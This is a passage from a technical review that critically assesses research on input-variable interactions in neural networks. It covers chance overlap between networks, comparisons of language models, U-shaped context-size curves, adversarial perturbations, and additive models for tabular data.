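### How much overlap chance produces

The random sets of Li and Zhang are too easy to beat because they ignore order. With ten variables, two networks are far more likely to pick the same single variable by chance than the same group of five, because there are fewer to choose from. If both networks choose their salient sets at random within each order, the expected overlap is the number of salient sets in the second network divided by the number of possible sets:

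| Order | Possible sets | Salient sets in each network | Overlap by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 44% |
| 3 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 4 | 210 | 20 | 10% |
| 5 | 252 | 20 | 8% |

The numbers of salient sets in this example are made up, but they show how steeply overlap can fall with order even when the networks have nothing in common. Each network has 89 salient interactions, and about 24, or 27%, would match by chance. If the 89 sets were drawn from all 1,024 without regard to order, only 9% would match. An overlap of 50% to 95% is still well above 27%, so the early result probably reflects real agreement, but less than the 5% baseline suggests.

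Requiring the same sign halves these rates if signs are random, but lowers them less if most effects are positive. For example, if 90% of the effects in each network are positive, the signs of a matching pair agree 82% of the time.

A stricter baseline would also account for which variables matter. Suppose two networks both ignore the same six of ten words. The other four form only six pairs, so if each network marks four of those pairs at random, the overlap will average 67%. This overlap arises because the networks use the same words, even if they combine them differently.

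The two VGG-16 networks compared in the previous section shared over 70% of the first-order effect but only 32.75% at the sixth order. This fall doesn't by itself show that simple interactions carry over better than complex ones, because the chance rate can differ between orders. If nine of the ten single patches were salient in each network, 70% would be no better than chance. At the sixth order, 20 salient sets out of 210 would give a chance rate of about 10%, so 32.75% would be strong evidence of agreement. These comparisons with chance are rough because the reported percentages are weighted by strength.

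### Extracting interactions from several networks at once

Chen and colleagues wanted to find interactions that networks have in common, so they changed the search to favour them. Instead of minimising the total size of the effects in each network separately, their method minimises

Σ max |Iᵢ(S)| + α Σ |Iᵢ(S)|,

where Iᵢ(S) is the effect of the set S in network i. The first sum takes the largest effect across the networks for each set, and the second adds up the effects in every network. Both sums cover AND and OR interactions, and α is between 0 and 1.

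Suppose α is 0 and the first network has an effect of +2 for the pair "never" and "fails". Giving the second network an effect of up to 2 for the same pair adds nothing to the total, while giving it an effect of 2 for a different pair adds 2. The search is therefore biased toward descriptions that use the same sets, but not toward effects with the same sign, since an effect of −2 in the second network would also add nothing. When Chen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1, the networks shared fewer interactions, but sparsity barely changed.

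The researchers tried the method on three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT judging film reviews, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicting the next word, and two image classifiers recognising the digit 3. The overlap was higher than when they searched each network separately. For one example sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions, compared with 16 under separate searches. The networks were again more likely to share low-order interactions than high-order ones.

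The method can't produce matching lists for just any two networks, because each list must reproduce its own network's outputs. But many different AND–OR lists can reproduce the same outputs. For any two words, the AND term plus the OR term always equals the sum of the two single-word terms, so adding 1 to the pair's AND and OR effects and subtracting 1 from each word's effect changes no output. Making these same changes to both networks' lists would create shared interactions that reflect nothing in either network. The penalty on total size discourages this, but Chen and colleagues also encourage the networks to use similar AND–OR splits, which makes it more likely.

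The extra overlap from joint extraction therefore isn't evidence that networks converge. A useful control would be to apply the method to two networks trained for unrelated tasks and count the interactions it reports as shared.

Separate searches have the opposite problem, since they can miss interactions that the networks share. As described earlier, two searches on the same BERT model had little overlap when they started from different values. Searches on two different networks are unlikely to overlap more than repeated searches on one network, unless they start from the same values. Studies of sharing should therefore report how much repeated searches on one network overlap, as well as how much overlap to expect by chance.

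### The June 2026 comparison of language models

Lou and colleagues compared about 15 open language models, including versions of Qwen and LLaMA, Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4, Falcon-7B, and the older BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. They used 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose ten meaningful words in each prompt as variables. They searched for interactions in each model separately, so the joint objective didn't inflate the overlap.

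| | Shared interactions | Unshared interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number per prediction | 2 to 22 | 58 to 78 |
| Order | mostly low | more often high |
| Average strength | much higher | lower |
| Direction | mostly towards the predicted word | positive and negative effects largely cancel |

Most interactions were therefore not shared, and chance could explain many of the shared ones. The ends of the two ranges both add up to 80, which suggests that the researchers kept the 80 largest effects for each model. There are 110 possible AND and OR interactions with one or two words. If half of each model's 80 were among these, two unrelated models would share about 15, or about 7 if the signs were random.

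The difference in strength is better evidence, because noise is unlikely to produce large effects for the same words in two models. However, single-word effects may be the strongest and the most likely to be shared, and a shared single-word effect shows only that both models respond to that word. To support the claim that models share phrase patterns, the difference would need to hold among interactions of two or more words.

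Group size partly explains the difference in cancellation. If equal effects have random signs, on average about 25% of their total strength remains after cancellation in a group of ten, but only about 10% in a group of seventy. The smaller shared group would therefore look more consistent even if its signs were as random as those of the unshared group.

Lou and colleagues also calculated how much of the prediction score comes from shared interactions. They divided the size of the shared interactions' net effect by the sum of the sizes of the shared and unshared net effects. For pairs of advanced models, the result was between 60.99% and 77.46%. They describe this as more than two-thirds, although 60.99% is less than that.

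This measure can be high even when models share very little. Suppose the shared effects add up to +3 and the unshared effects are +10 and −9, which net to +1. The measure is then 75%, although the shared interactions account for just 3 of the 22 units of total strength. The figures are compatible with models agreeing on the main reasons for a prediction, but they don't show that most of the interactions are the same.

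The paper also reports that advanced models share more interactions with each other than BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B do with other models, and suggests that stronger models converge on common patterns. BERT and RoBERTa are a poor test of this because they were trained to fill in missing words, so predicting the next word is an unusual task for them. Falcon-7B was trained to predict the next word, but it differs from the newer models in its training data as well as its ability.

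### The August 2026 pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In each pair, the two models shared a high proportion of their interaction strength, especially at orders one and two. Interactions of orders eight to ten were too few to support a conclusion.

This study used the joint extraction method, so it probably found more overlap than separate searches would, although it required matching signs, which the joint objective doesn't reward. The researchers also explained only words that both models ranked as the most likely continuation. Lou and colleagues similarly picked the word with the best combined rank. A fair comparison requires explaining the same word, but choosing words that both models rank highly makes it more likely that both have strong positive effects. The results therefore apply to predictions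 on which the models already agree.

### Sharing across inputs

Interactions could also recur from one input to another within the same network. In a 3D shape classifier that Li and Zhang studied, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame had a positive effect for all five motorbikes they illustrate, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually had a negative one.

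To measure this more generally, Zhang and colleagues made a "dictionary" of the 100 interactions that were most often salient across inputs of one category, and calculated what share of each input's salient interactions it contained, on average. They used 50 photographs of people wearing glasses from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, with nine hand-labelled parts in each. The dictionaries contained 83.0% of the salient interactions for the faces and 68.7% for the motorbikes. Li and Zhang had earlier found that 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80%.

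The baseline here is also too low if it assumes a random dictionary of 100, which would cover only about 10% of the 1,024 candidates. Nine parts give 18 single-part interactions and 72 pairs, counting AND and OR separately, so a dictionary of 100 could include all 90. If 83% of the salient interactions involved one or two parts, this dictionary would cover 83% of them, even if they varied randomly from face to face. The result may therefore reflect only the finding that interactions are low-order.

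Testing the dictionary on the same inputs used to build it also raises its score. If each of 50 faces had 30 salient interactions chosen at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 26% of them, because some would recur by chance. Building the dictionary from half of the faces and testing it on the other half would avoid this. Comparing its score with that of a dictionary of all single parts and pairs would then show whether particular combinations recur.

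Sign consistency is more informative because dictionary size doesn't affect it. Li and Zhang calculated how often each interaction, when salient, pushed in its more common direction. The average, which gave more weight to frequent interactions, was usually above 80%. If signs were random, an interaction salient in only three inputs would score 75% on average, while one salient in 50 would score about 56%. The high average is therefore good evidence for frequent interactions but weak evidence for rare ones.

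### Common origins and random differences

Separately trained language models may agree because they learned from much of the same text. WikiText comes from Wikipedia, a standard source of training data, so many of the models Lou and colleagues tested had probably seen its passages. Two models that had memorised the same sentence could respond to the same words without having learned the same general pattern. Testing both models on prompts written after they were trained would rule out this explanation.

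Some of the models are also related more directly. Lou and colleagues treat DeepSeek as a separate family from LLaMA, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Agreement between it and LLaMA3-8B may come from their shared origin. Zhang and colleagues' pairs don't have this overlap because each distilled model comes from a different family than its partner, though the paired models could still share training text.

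For image networks, the researchers can control the training data and the starting parameters. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, studied which inputs lead a network to develop high-order interactions that cancel each other out. They call these inputs confusing, and identify them by the average order of their interactions, weighted by strength. (Junpeng Zhang led this study, and Quanshi Zhang was its corresponding author.)

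Two image classifiers with similar accuracy usually differed in which inputs were confusing for them. To find out why, the researchers copied the first nine layers of a trained ResNet-56 into two other networks and trained these on separate sets of 1,000 images. Largely the same test images were confusing for both networks, and the overlap was greater than between networks that had different early layers but the same training images. In a further test, sharing only the first layer was enough to produce this effect. Changing the later layers or the architecture made less difference, and experiments with BERT-Tiny on film reviews gave similar results.

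A network's interactions on a particular input can therefore depend heavily on chance during training. One network may have simple interactions on an image where an equally accurate network has complex ones. This fits Lou and colleagues' finding that shared interactions dominated for some prompts and unshared ones for others.

However, the copied layers came from trained networks, so the experiment shows the influence of trained early layers and only indirectly that of their random starting values. The measurement may also exaggerate this influence because, for images, the researchers masked features inside the network instead of pixels. Perhaps only networks with identical early layers had the same features masked, which would increase their measured agreement. Masking the original pixels would show how much of the agreement remains.

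## Pairwise interactions that depend on a large context

Quanshi Zhang's group also uses the word "order" in a second measure, which describes how strongly two input variables interact when exactly m other variables are visible. Here m is the context size. In December 2025, members of the group and colleagues at other Chinese universities reported that pairs interact strongly when nearly all other variables are masked or nearly all are visible, but weakly in between. The strong interactions at large context sizes seem to contradict the claim that networks rely on interactions among a few variables, but whether they do depends on how context size relates to the order of AND interactions.

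### From context size to AND interactions

For two variables i and j, and a set S of other visible variables, the pair's effect is

Δ(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S).

Δ is the change from adding both variables, minus the changes from adding each alone. The reading at context size m is the average of Δ over all C(n−2,m) sets S of m variables. At m = 0, the reading is the pair's AND effect, which was +3 for "never" and "fails".

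In larger contexts, each of the four outputs is the sum of the AND effects of every visible group. Groups that lack i or j cancel out, which leaves

Δ(i,j,S) = Σ I(T∪{i,j}),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, give this formula and call the measure a "mixture of interactions of different orders". An AND interaction among i, j and k other variables contributes only when all k are visible, which happens in a share C(m,k)/C(n−2,k) of the contexts. With ten variables, a single AND interaction of size 1 gives these readings:

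| Variables in the AND interaction | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i and j | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j and one other | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| i, j and two others | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| i, j and four others | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| all ten | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At m = 8, the pairwise measure cannot distinguish an interaction among three variables from one among ten. Many weak interactions can also produce a large value, because the measure sums 256 AND effects when all eight other variables are visible. If each effect were 0.01, the total would be 2.56, even though none of them would pass a salience threshold of 0.05.

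The 2020 note also proposes a purified measure, which subtracts the contributions of smaller groups. Later studies of context size by the same researchers use the mixture instead. They describe strong readings at large m as complex patterns involving a great many variables, a description the formula doesn't support.

### The U-shaped curve

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured 23 architectures on ten datasets, counting each depth of the same design separately:

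| Input | Architectures | Datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and four ResNets | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Images | five vision transformers | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| 3D point clouds | five, including PointNet and DGCNN | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
| Text | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA |
| Tables | fully connected networks with 5 and 8 layers | US census incomes, TV news |

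They averaged the absolute value of each pair's measured interaction over pairs and inputs at each context size, then divided by the average across context sizes. The resulting strength was typically high when less than 10% or more than 90% of the other variables, such as image patches, were visible, and lowest when about 50% were.

The study extends Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, which covered only the older image classifiers and the tabular networks. For each of 50 correctly classified images, the researchers sampled 200 pairs of nearby patches and 100 contexts per context size. They masked patches by replacing them with the average pixel value. Large contexts had stronger effects on tabular data than on images.

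The tests are impressively broad, but the text models are small and old, and none is a modern chatbot. The measurements at small m also reflect how a network responds to a nearly blank input, so missingness bias could explain some of their strength.

### The argument from gradient variance

Deng and colleagues explain the dip with a proof about training. The proof starts by decomposing the output on the full input exactly into the effects of single variables and a weighted sum of the pair readings at every context size. With n variables, a reading at context size m has weight (n−m−1)/(n(n−1)). For ten variables, the weight falls from 0.1 at m = 0 to about 0.011 at m = 8.

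Each training step changes the parameters along the gradient of the output, so the step also splits into one part for each pair and context size. Each part is the weight times an average of gradients over C(n−2,m) contexts. If those gradients are independent, average to zero and have the same variance, they partly cancel, and the typical size of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts. The strength of learning at context size m is therefore proportional to

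(n−m−1) / √C(n−2,m).

The same cancellation affects the measurement itself. Suppose the 1,024 outputs for ten variables are independent random numbers. The reading at m = 0 or m = 8 comes from a single context, but the reading at m = 4 is an average over 70, so it is typically about an eighth as large. Random numbers produce a perfectly symmetric U without any training:

| Context size m | Contexts | Typical reading for random outputs | Predicted learning strength |
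| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

(Both of the last two columns are relative to their values at m = 0.)

The predicted strength barely rises at large context sizes, and the rise shrinks as the number of variables grows. For an image of 200 patches, the predicted strength falls to 7% at m = 1, is nearly zero in the middle and rises to only 0.5% at the largest context. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that with 100 or more variables, the theory predicts non-negligible strength only at the smallest contexts. Deng and colleagues closely match the measured curves by replacing n, the number of variables, with a much smaller number, arguing that networks'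 internal features are redundant. Because that number is adjustable, the match is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

Wu and colleagues also reject the theory because the gradients in two graph networks did not follow a normal distribution, but the proof doesn't need normality. Its assumption that the gradients are independent is more doubtful. Two half-masked images that differ in one patch usually produce similar outputs and similar gradients, which cancel much less than independent gradients would.

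### Untrained networks and exceptions

If the U comes mostly from averaging, it should appear before training. Wu and colleagues tested this with the original code. They trained a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, a design that mixes information from all patches directly, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With random parameters, both networks already had stronger effects at small and large contexts than at middle ones, and training changed the curves only slightly. Deng and colleagues report that the U appears by the tenth epoch and conclude that it is intrinsic to how networks learn. The results from untrained networks are strong evidence against that conclusion, at least for image classifiers.

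To avoid averaging over contexts, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, plotted the spread of Δ across individual contexts for four image classifiers. They also kept its sign, which most studies discard. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, Δ at the smallest contexts tended to be positive for correctly classified images and negative for misclassified ones. ResNet-18 showed no clear difference between the two groups. The samples contained only 50 images each, but the contrast between the networks suggests that curves of absolute strength can hide real differences.

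The U-shaped curve isn't universal either, because training can produce strong interactions in middle-sized contexts. Wu and colleagues trained two graph networks to predict properties of small molecules, and measured interactions by removing atoms instead of masking them. Before training, pairs of atoms interacted most strongly in small contexts. After training, the interactions in one network were strongest with roughly 50% to 80% of the atoms present. This network links each atom to its eight nearest neighbours, and in one dataset its curve peaked at nine atoms, so the peak may partly reflect the network's design.

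The dip might also arise partly because half-masked photographs are unfamiliar to the network. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) hypothesizes that training on masked images strengthens middle-context interactions. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because nearly blank images are even less familiar, yet the interactions measured on them are strong. *MogaNet* (2022) treats the dip as a defect and presents an image classifier designed to strengthen middle-context interactions.

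### Training networks to favour a context size

Deng and colleagues also tried to change the curve. They compared outputs on two nested sets of visible variables, S₁ and S₂, which contain shares r₁ and r₂ of the input:

Δu = average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁)·v(S₁).

If the fully masked output is zero and the variables don't interact, the average output with 70% of the input shown is 7/3 of the average output with 30% shown, so Δu is zero. Interactions make Δu nonzero. Δu includes pair effects at every context size up to about r₂n, with the most weight on sizes near r₁n.

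One added training loss trains the network to classify inputs correctly from Δu alone, which strengthens interactions at the chosen context sizes. The other pushes the prediction from Δu towards equal probabilities for all classes, which weakens those interactions. In the image experiments, the researchers made small-context networks by suppressing the range from 0.7n to n, large-context networks by suppressing 0 to 0.5n, and middle-context networks by encouraging 0.3n to 0.7n. The measured curves moved as intended.

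The 18 modified networks in the 2021 paper, which spanned three image architectures and two datasets, all had test accuracies within 2.7 percentage points of their normally trained counterparts. Networks can therefore use middle contexts without losing much accuracy, even if they don't normally do so.

Other properties changed much more. The losses below are for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under adversarial attack for an eight-layer network on the census data, with the losses set to favour the same ranges:

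| Favoured contexts | Training loss | Gap between training and test loss | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small | 0.093 | 0.384 | 44.7% |
| no preference | 0.004 | 0.580 | 39.3% |
| middle | – | – | 18.1% |
| large | 0.004 | 0.761 | 2.0% |

On the TV news data, the differences under attack were in the same direction but smaller, from 28.9% down to 20.6%. These results agree with *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that adversarial perturbations mainly change large-context effects.

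Because this is an intervention, it is better causal evidence about overfitting than the studies that only observed AND order rising during training. But almost any restriction on a network tends to raise its training loss and narrow the gap between training and test loss. Comparing the small-context network with one under a standard restriction, such as weight decay, set to give the same training loss would show whether context size itself matters. The small-context AlexNet also had a lower test loss than the normal one, about 0.48 against 0.58, but a slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its test loss may be lower because it is less overconfident when it is wrong.

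### How far the U conflicts with low order

The strength of a pairwise interaction can be U-shaped in the context size m even when no interaction involves more than three variables. For example, suppose that two of ten variables, i and j, have a pair effect of +1, and that each of the eight triples containing both has an effect of −0.25. The pair's measured interaction is then 1 at m = 0, 0 at m = 4 and −1 at m = 8, so its absolute strength falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1.

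The curve still gives some information about order. If a network had only single-variable and pair effects, each pair's reading would be the same at all context sizes, so the curve would be flat. If no interaction involved more than three variables, each pair's reading would be a straight line in m. The average strength at the 10% and 90% points of the range would be at least 80% of the average at the two ends, and the curve could not peak in the middle. A steeper drop near the ends, or a middle peak like the one in the graph networks, requires interactions among at least four variables.

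The 2021 paper found sparse AND effects in the kind of tabular network whose curves it measured. In five-layer networks trained on the census and TV news data, most AND effects were close to zero and only a few were large. Sparse AND interactions can evidently occur alongside strong large-context effects.

These findings conflict mainly with using a good fit on random maskings to explain the full input. A pair's Fourier coefficient is a quarter of Δ averaged over all contexts, and most contexts are of middling size. With ten variables, 71% of them contain three to five of the other eight. With 300 words, nearly all contain close to half of the others, which is where the U-shaped curves are lowest. Weak pair effects in that range would help explain why additive surrogates do so well on long reviews. They would also make R² on random maskings a poor measure of how well a surrogate captures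 the stronger pair effects in nearly complete text. Researchers could measure those effects directly with four model runs per pair, since each pair has only one context when all the other words are visible. Comparing the results with a SPEX surrogate's predictions for the same pairs would show whether its low-order terms remain accurate in nearly complete text.

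## Adversarial perturbations and large-context interactions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Quanshi Zhang's group argues that these perturbations work mainly by disrupting pairwise interactions that depend on a large context.

### Normal and perturbed images

Jie Ren and colleagues compared normal and perturbed ImageNet photographs in six image classifiers: three ResNets, a Wide-ResNet, a DenseNet and VGG-16. They tested a standard version of each and an adversarially trained one, which had learned from perturbed images with the correct labels. They divided each image into 256 patches and measured how 200 random pairs of patches interacted in their effect on the log probability of the correct class, using 100 contexts for each context size.

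In a standard ResNet-18, the average pair reading with 95% of the patches visible fell from 0.01 on normal images to −0.059 on perturbed ones. With less than half of the patches visible, the readings fell only slightly. The researchers also added up the absolute changes at eleven context sizes and calculated the share at each. The table gives seven of these shares for ResNet-18, with a calculated column for comparison:

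| Patches visible | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | If only three-patch AND effects changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 70% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| 90% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| 95% | 38.3% | 16.0% | 15.1% |

The concentration at large contexts also appeared when the researchers masked patches with zeros instead of average values, and in a ResNet-50 that other researchers had made robust by a different method.

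These shares overstate how much the largest contexts contribute to the wrong answer. In the formula that rebuilds the full output from pair readings, a reading with 95% of the patches visible has about a sixth of the weight of one with 70% visible. If all the changes point in the same direction, contexts above 50% account for roughly three-quarters of the weighted change in the standard network, but those above 90% account for about an eighth. In the adversarially trained network, slightly more than half of the weighted change comes from contexts below 50%.

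### The size of the AND sets involved

Readings at a large context also include the effects of all the smaller sets that contain the pair, so a change there doesn't show that the perturbation changed the effect of a large AND set. Each pair belongs to 254 sets of three patches. If the perturbation lowered the effect of each of those sets by 0.0003, the reading at a 95% context would fall by about 0.07, as it did in ResNet-18.

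If only three-patch effects changed, the readings would change in proportion to the context size. The last column of the table shows the resulting shares, which are close to those of the adversarially trained network. Explaining that network's results therefore requires no interactions among more than three patches.

The standard network's changes rise too steeply for this explanation. A mixture of AND effects among five patches and AND effects among about twenty would closely reproduce its shares, though other mixtures could too. Perturbations seem to affect sets of more than three patches in standard networks, but the measurements don't require sets close to as large as the context, which is over 240 patches at 95%.

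Li and Zhang found that AND interactions involving more input variables were usually more sensitive to adversarial perturbations in a VGG-16 network trained on handwritten digits. But the AND formula also magnifies random irregularities more for interactions with more variables, so a fair test would compare the adversarial perturbation with random noise that disturbs the masked outputs equally.

### Masking also hides the perturbation

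When researchers mask a patch of a perturbed image, they also remove the perturbation in that patch. With 10% of the patches visible, 90% of the perturbation is missing, so interactions measured in small contexts should change little. Researchers also choose the perturbation to fool the network on the complete image, so it should work best there. Jie Ren and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies partly on the fact that larger contexts contain more perturbed pixels. But that is true of any perturbation that covers the whole image, so it doesn't show that large-context interactions are a special weakness of networks.

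The study's signed average also says less about pairs than it seems to. Let V(k) be the average output with k patches visible. Averaged over all pairs, the reading at context size m is exactly

V(m+2) − 2V(m+1) + V(m).

The average interaction is the curvature of the average output as more patches appear. If each perturbed patch lowered the output by a fixed amount, the gap between the normal and perturbed curves would grow linearly and the average interactions would not change. Large-context interactions change most when the gap widens quickly near the end. The result could therefore simply mean that the perturbation becomes much more effective as the last patches appear, whichever patches they are.

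The published values don't seem to describe typical pairs, either. Applied to all pairs, they would imply that the log probability of the correct class fell by about 130, but the researchers set the attacks to lower that class's raw score by about 8. Perhaps the sampled pairs interacted unusually strongly, or the single-patch effects, which the researchers ignored as small, were large.

### Interactions in adversarially trained networks

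Jie Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness of adversarially trained networks to small-context interactions that are more specific to one class. For each pair, they divided the size of the average interaction across contexts by the average size of the individual interactions. For example, a pair whose interaction is +1 in three-quarters of contexts and −1 in the rest scores 0.5. Adversarially trained networks scored higher, especially at small contexts.

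In their explanation, the small-context interactions of a peacock's body clearly indicate a peacock, so an attack can't easily reuse them to build the large-context interactions of a bicycle. The score doesn't test this explanation because it measures only how consistently a pair affects one class. A pair that always supported both "peacock" and "turkey" would get a perfect score. Adversarial training might also raise the score by making the network respond more smoothly to changes in context.

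The researchers also tried to undo the attacks by removing large-context interactions. They replaced random pixels in misclassified images with the average of the surrounding pixels. Replacing 30% of the pixels corrected 44% of the images for the standard ResNet-18, while masking a solid square covering a quarter of the image corrected only 7%. This fits their account, but scattered replacements also smooth out fine pixel patterns across the whole image, whereas the square leaves three-quarters of the perturbation intact. The corrections could therefore come from the loss of interactions or from damage to the perturbation itself, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

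The training experiments by Deng and colleagues, described in the previous section, are better evidence because they changed the context sizes that networks favoured. On the census data, however, the networks that favoured middle contexts were also much less robust than normal ones. If large contexts were the main weakness, shifting the emphasis from them to middle contexts should have improved robustness. The training method may have made these networks fragile, or large-context interactions may have stayed strong in absolute terms while their share fell. Either way, context size doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness.

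### Interactions within the perturbation

Perturbations made for one network often also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, studied transfer using a different kind of interaction. They kept the original image visible and divided the perturbation, rather than the image, into parts. Their v(S) is how far the highest-scoring wrong class leads the correct class when only the parts in S are added. Parts interact positively when together they increase this lead by more than the sum of their separate contributions.

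The average interaction over all pairs is simple to calculate from the difference between what each part adds when every other part is present and what it adds alone. If a part adds 0.5 with the others present and 0.2 alone, its difference is 0.3. The average interaction is the mean of these differences over all parts, divided by the number of other parts.

Wang and colleagues tested how well adversarial perturbations transferred between two ResNets and two DenseNets, in both directions. They found a negative correlation between how strongly a perturbation's parts interacted and how much it damaged the second network. Each data point was an average over the test images for one attack setting, so the correlation describes differences between settings and may not hold for individual images.

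The researchers also penalised interactions while generating the perturbations. For perturbations made on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception-v4, the attack success rate rose from 37.6% to 63.0%, and most other pairs of networks showed gains of more than 10 percentage points. Transfer to three networks trained to resist attacks started low but also improved, in one case from 9.8% to 29.8%. These gains are good causal evidence that the penalty improves transfer, but the penalty may work by changing something else correlated with interactions.

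This finding describes how parts of a perturbation combine, averaged over every context size, so it doesn't support the claim about large contexts, despite the similar terminology. It also doesn't identify which groups of image patches the network uses or test whether networks have sparse or low-order interactions.

### The claim about twelve methods

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, argue that twelve published methods of improving transfer all work by reducing interactions within the perturbation. Their proofs rest on four simplifications:

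- The network is a classifier, and the attack uses the standard cross-entropy loss.
- A quadratic function approximates this loss near the original image.
- The perturbation hardly changes which of the network's internal units are active.
- The proofs leave out the steps that attacks use to limit the size of a perturbation.

Some of the proofs hold only under further restrictions, such as two classes or a single attack step. For a few methods, the paper relies on analogy instead of a full proof. For example, it treats one method as roughly equivalent to randomly dropping parts of the network, which the group had earlier shown to reduce interactions.

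The quadratic approximation also conflicts with the paper's explanation of one of the twelve methods. That explanation depends on interactions being much stronger in large contexts, but under an exactly quadratic loss, the interaction between two parts of the perturbation is the same whichever other parts are present.

Weaker interactions would explain better transfer only if they cause it. To argue that they do, Zhang and colleagues assume that different networks recognise a class in somewhat similar ways but usually differ in which wrong class they rank second. A perturbation that pushes a cat photograph strongly towards "dog" may then fail on a network whose second choice is "horse". They argue that perturbations with weaker interactions spread their effect over more wrong classes and so transfer better. This explanation is plausible, but it's a theory about classes and would need its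 own test.

The paper's mathematics suggests a simpler description. Under the quadratic approximation, the total interaction is

δᵀHδ,

where δ is the perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This expression measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the perturbation. (It also includes the effect of each part on itself, which the experiments leave out, but this is probably minor when there are hundreds of parts.) Reducing interactions therefore means finding a perturbation along which the loss curves less.

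Other researchers have reached a similar result without interactions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (Long, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that perturbations transfer better when they lie in flat regions of the loss. The methods may well share a mechanism, but flatness describes it at least as well as interactions do.

### Other explanations of adversarial vulnerability

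Jie Ren and colleagues discuss several older explanations of adversarial perturbations. One, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so many tiny effects add up. If 150,000 pixel values each change by 0.01 in the harmful direction and each has a weight of 0.002, the score shifts by 3 without any interaction between pixels. The finding that perturbations with weaker interactions transfer better fits this explanation well, since pixel changes with purely linear effects don't interact at all.

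According to Ilyas and colleagues, networks learn features that predict the correct class but that small changes to the input can reverse. This is compatible with interactions being important, because such a feature could be a combination of distant patches. It could also be a texture inside one patch, which measurements of interactions between patches would not detect.

A third explanation is that perturbations exploit high-frequency features, patterns that change rapidly from pixel to pixel. Jie Ren and colleagues report that large-context interactions distinguish perturbed images from normal ones better than frequencies do. But the comparison favours interactions, because they are calculated from the network's output, which the attack was designed to change, while the frequencies are calculated from the image alone. A measure can also be good at detecting an attack without explaining why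 the attack works. For example, the network's output would be an excellent detector here, because the perturbations made the correct class's score collapse.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies vision transformers and attributes the pattern of an attack's effects to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap. When an attack made a network mistake a truck for a car, it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The overlap between classes in the final layer predicted these side effects, with an average correlation of up to 0.89. The correlation weakened when that layer had more dimensions and the classes needed to overlap less. These results are stronger evidence about which classes an attack affects than about which image patches it disrupts,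 so the large-context account could still be true.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) found that imperceptible changes to an image can greatly alter a vision transformer's internal representations, particularly in later layers. They didn't measure interactions between patches, so their results neither support nor contradict the large-context account.

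Nobody seems to have independently replicated the 2021 context-size measurements between 2023 and 2026, or directly tried to refute them. The 2025 study by Deng and colleagues isn't independent, because it shares an author, Quanshi Zhang, with the 2021 work. It measured context-size curves in vision and language transformers, but tested robustness to attack only in small networks trained on tabular data.

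## Additive and pairwise models against deep networks on tabular data

Researchers use masked-output measurements to look for low-order structure in a trained network. They can also restrict a model to low-order interactions from the start and measure how much accuracy it loses. If a model that can use only single variables and pairs predicts as well as an unrestricted network, the task seems to need little beyond pairs. Nearly all of these comparisons use tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a measurement, such as blood pressure.

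### How the restricted models work

A generalised additive model with pairwise terms has the form

F(x) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

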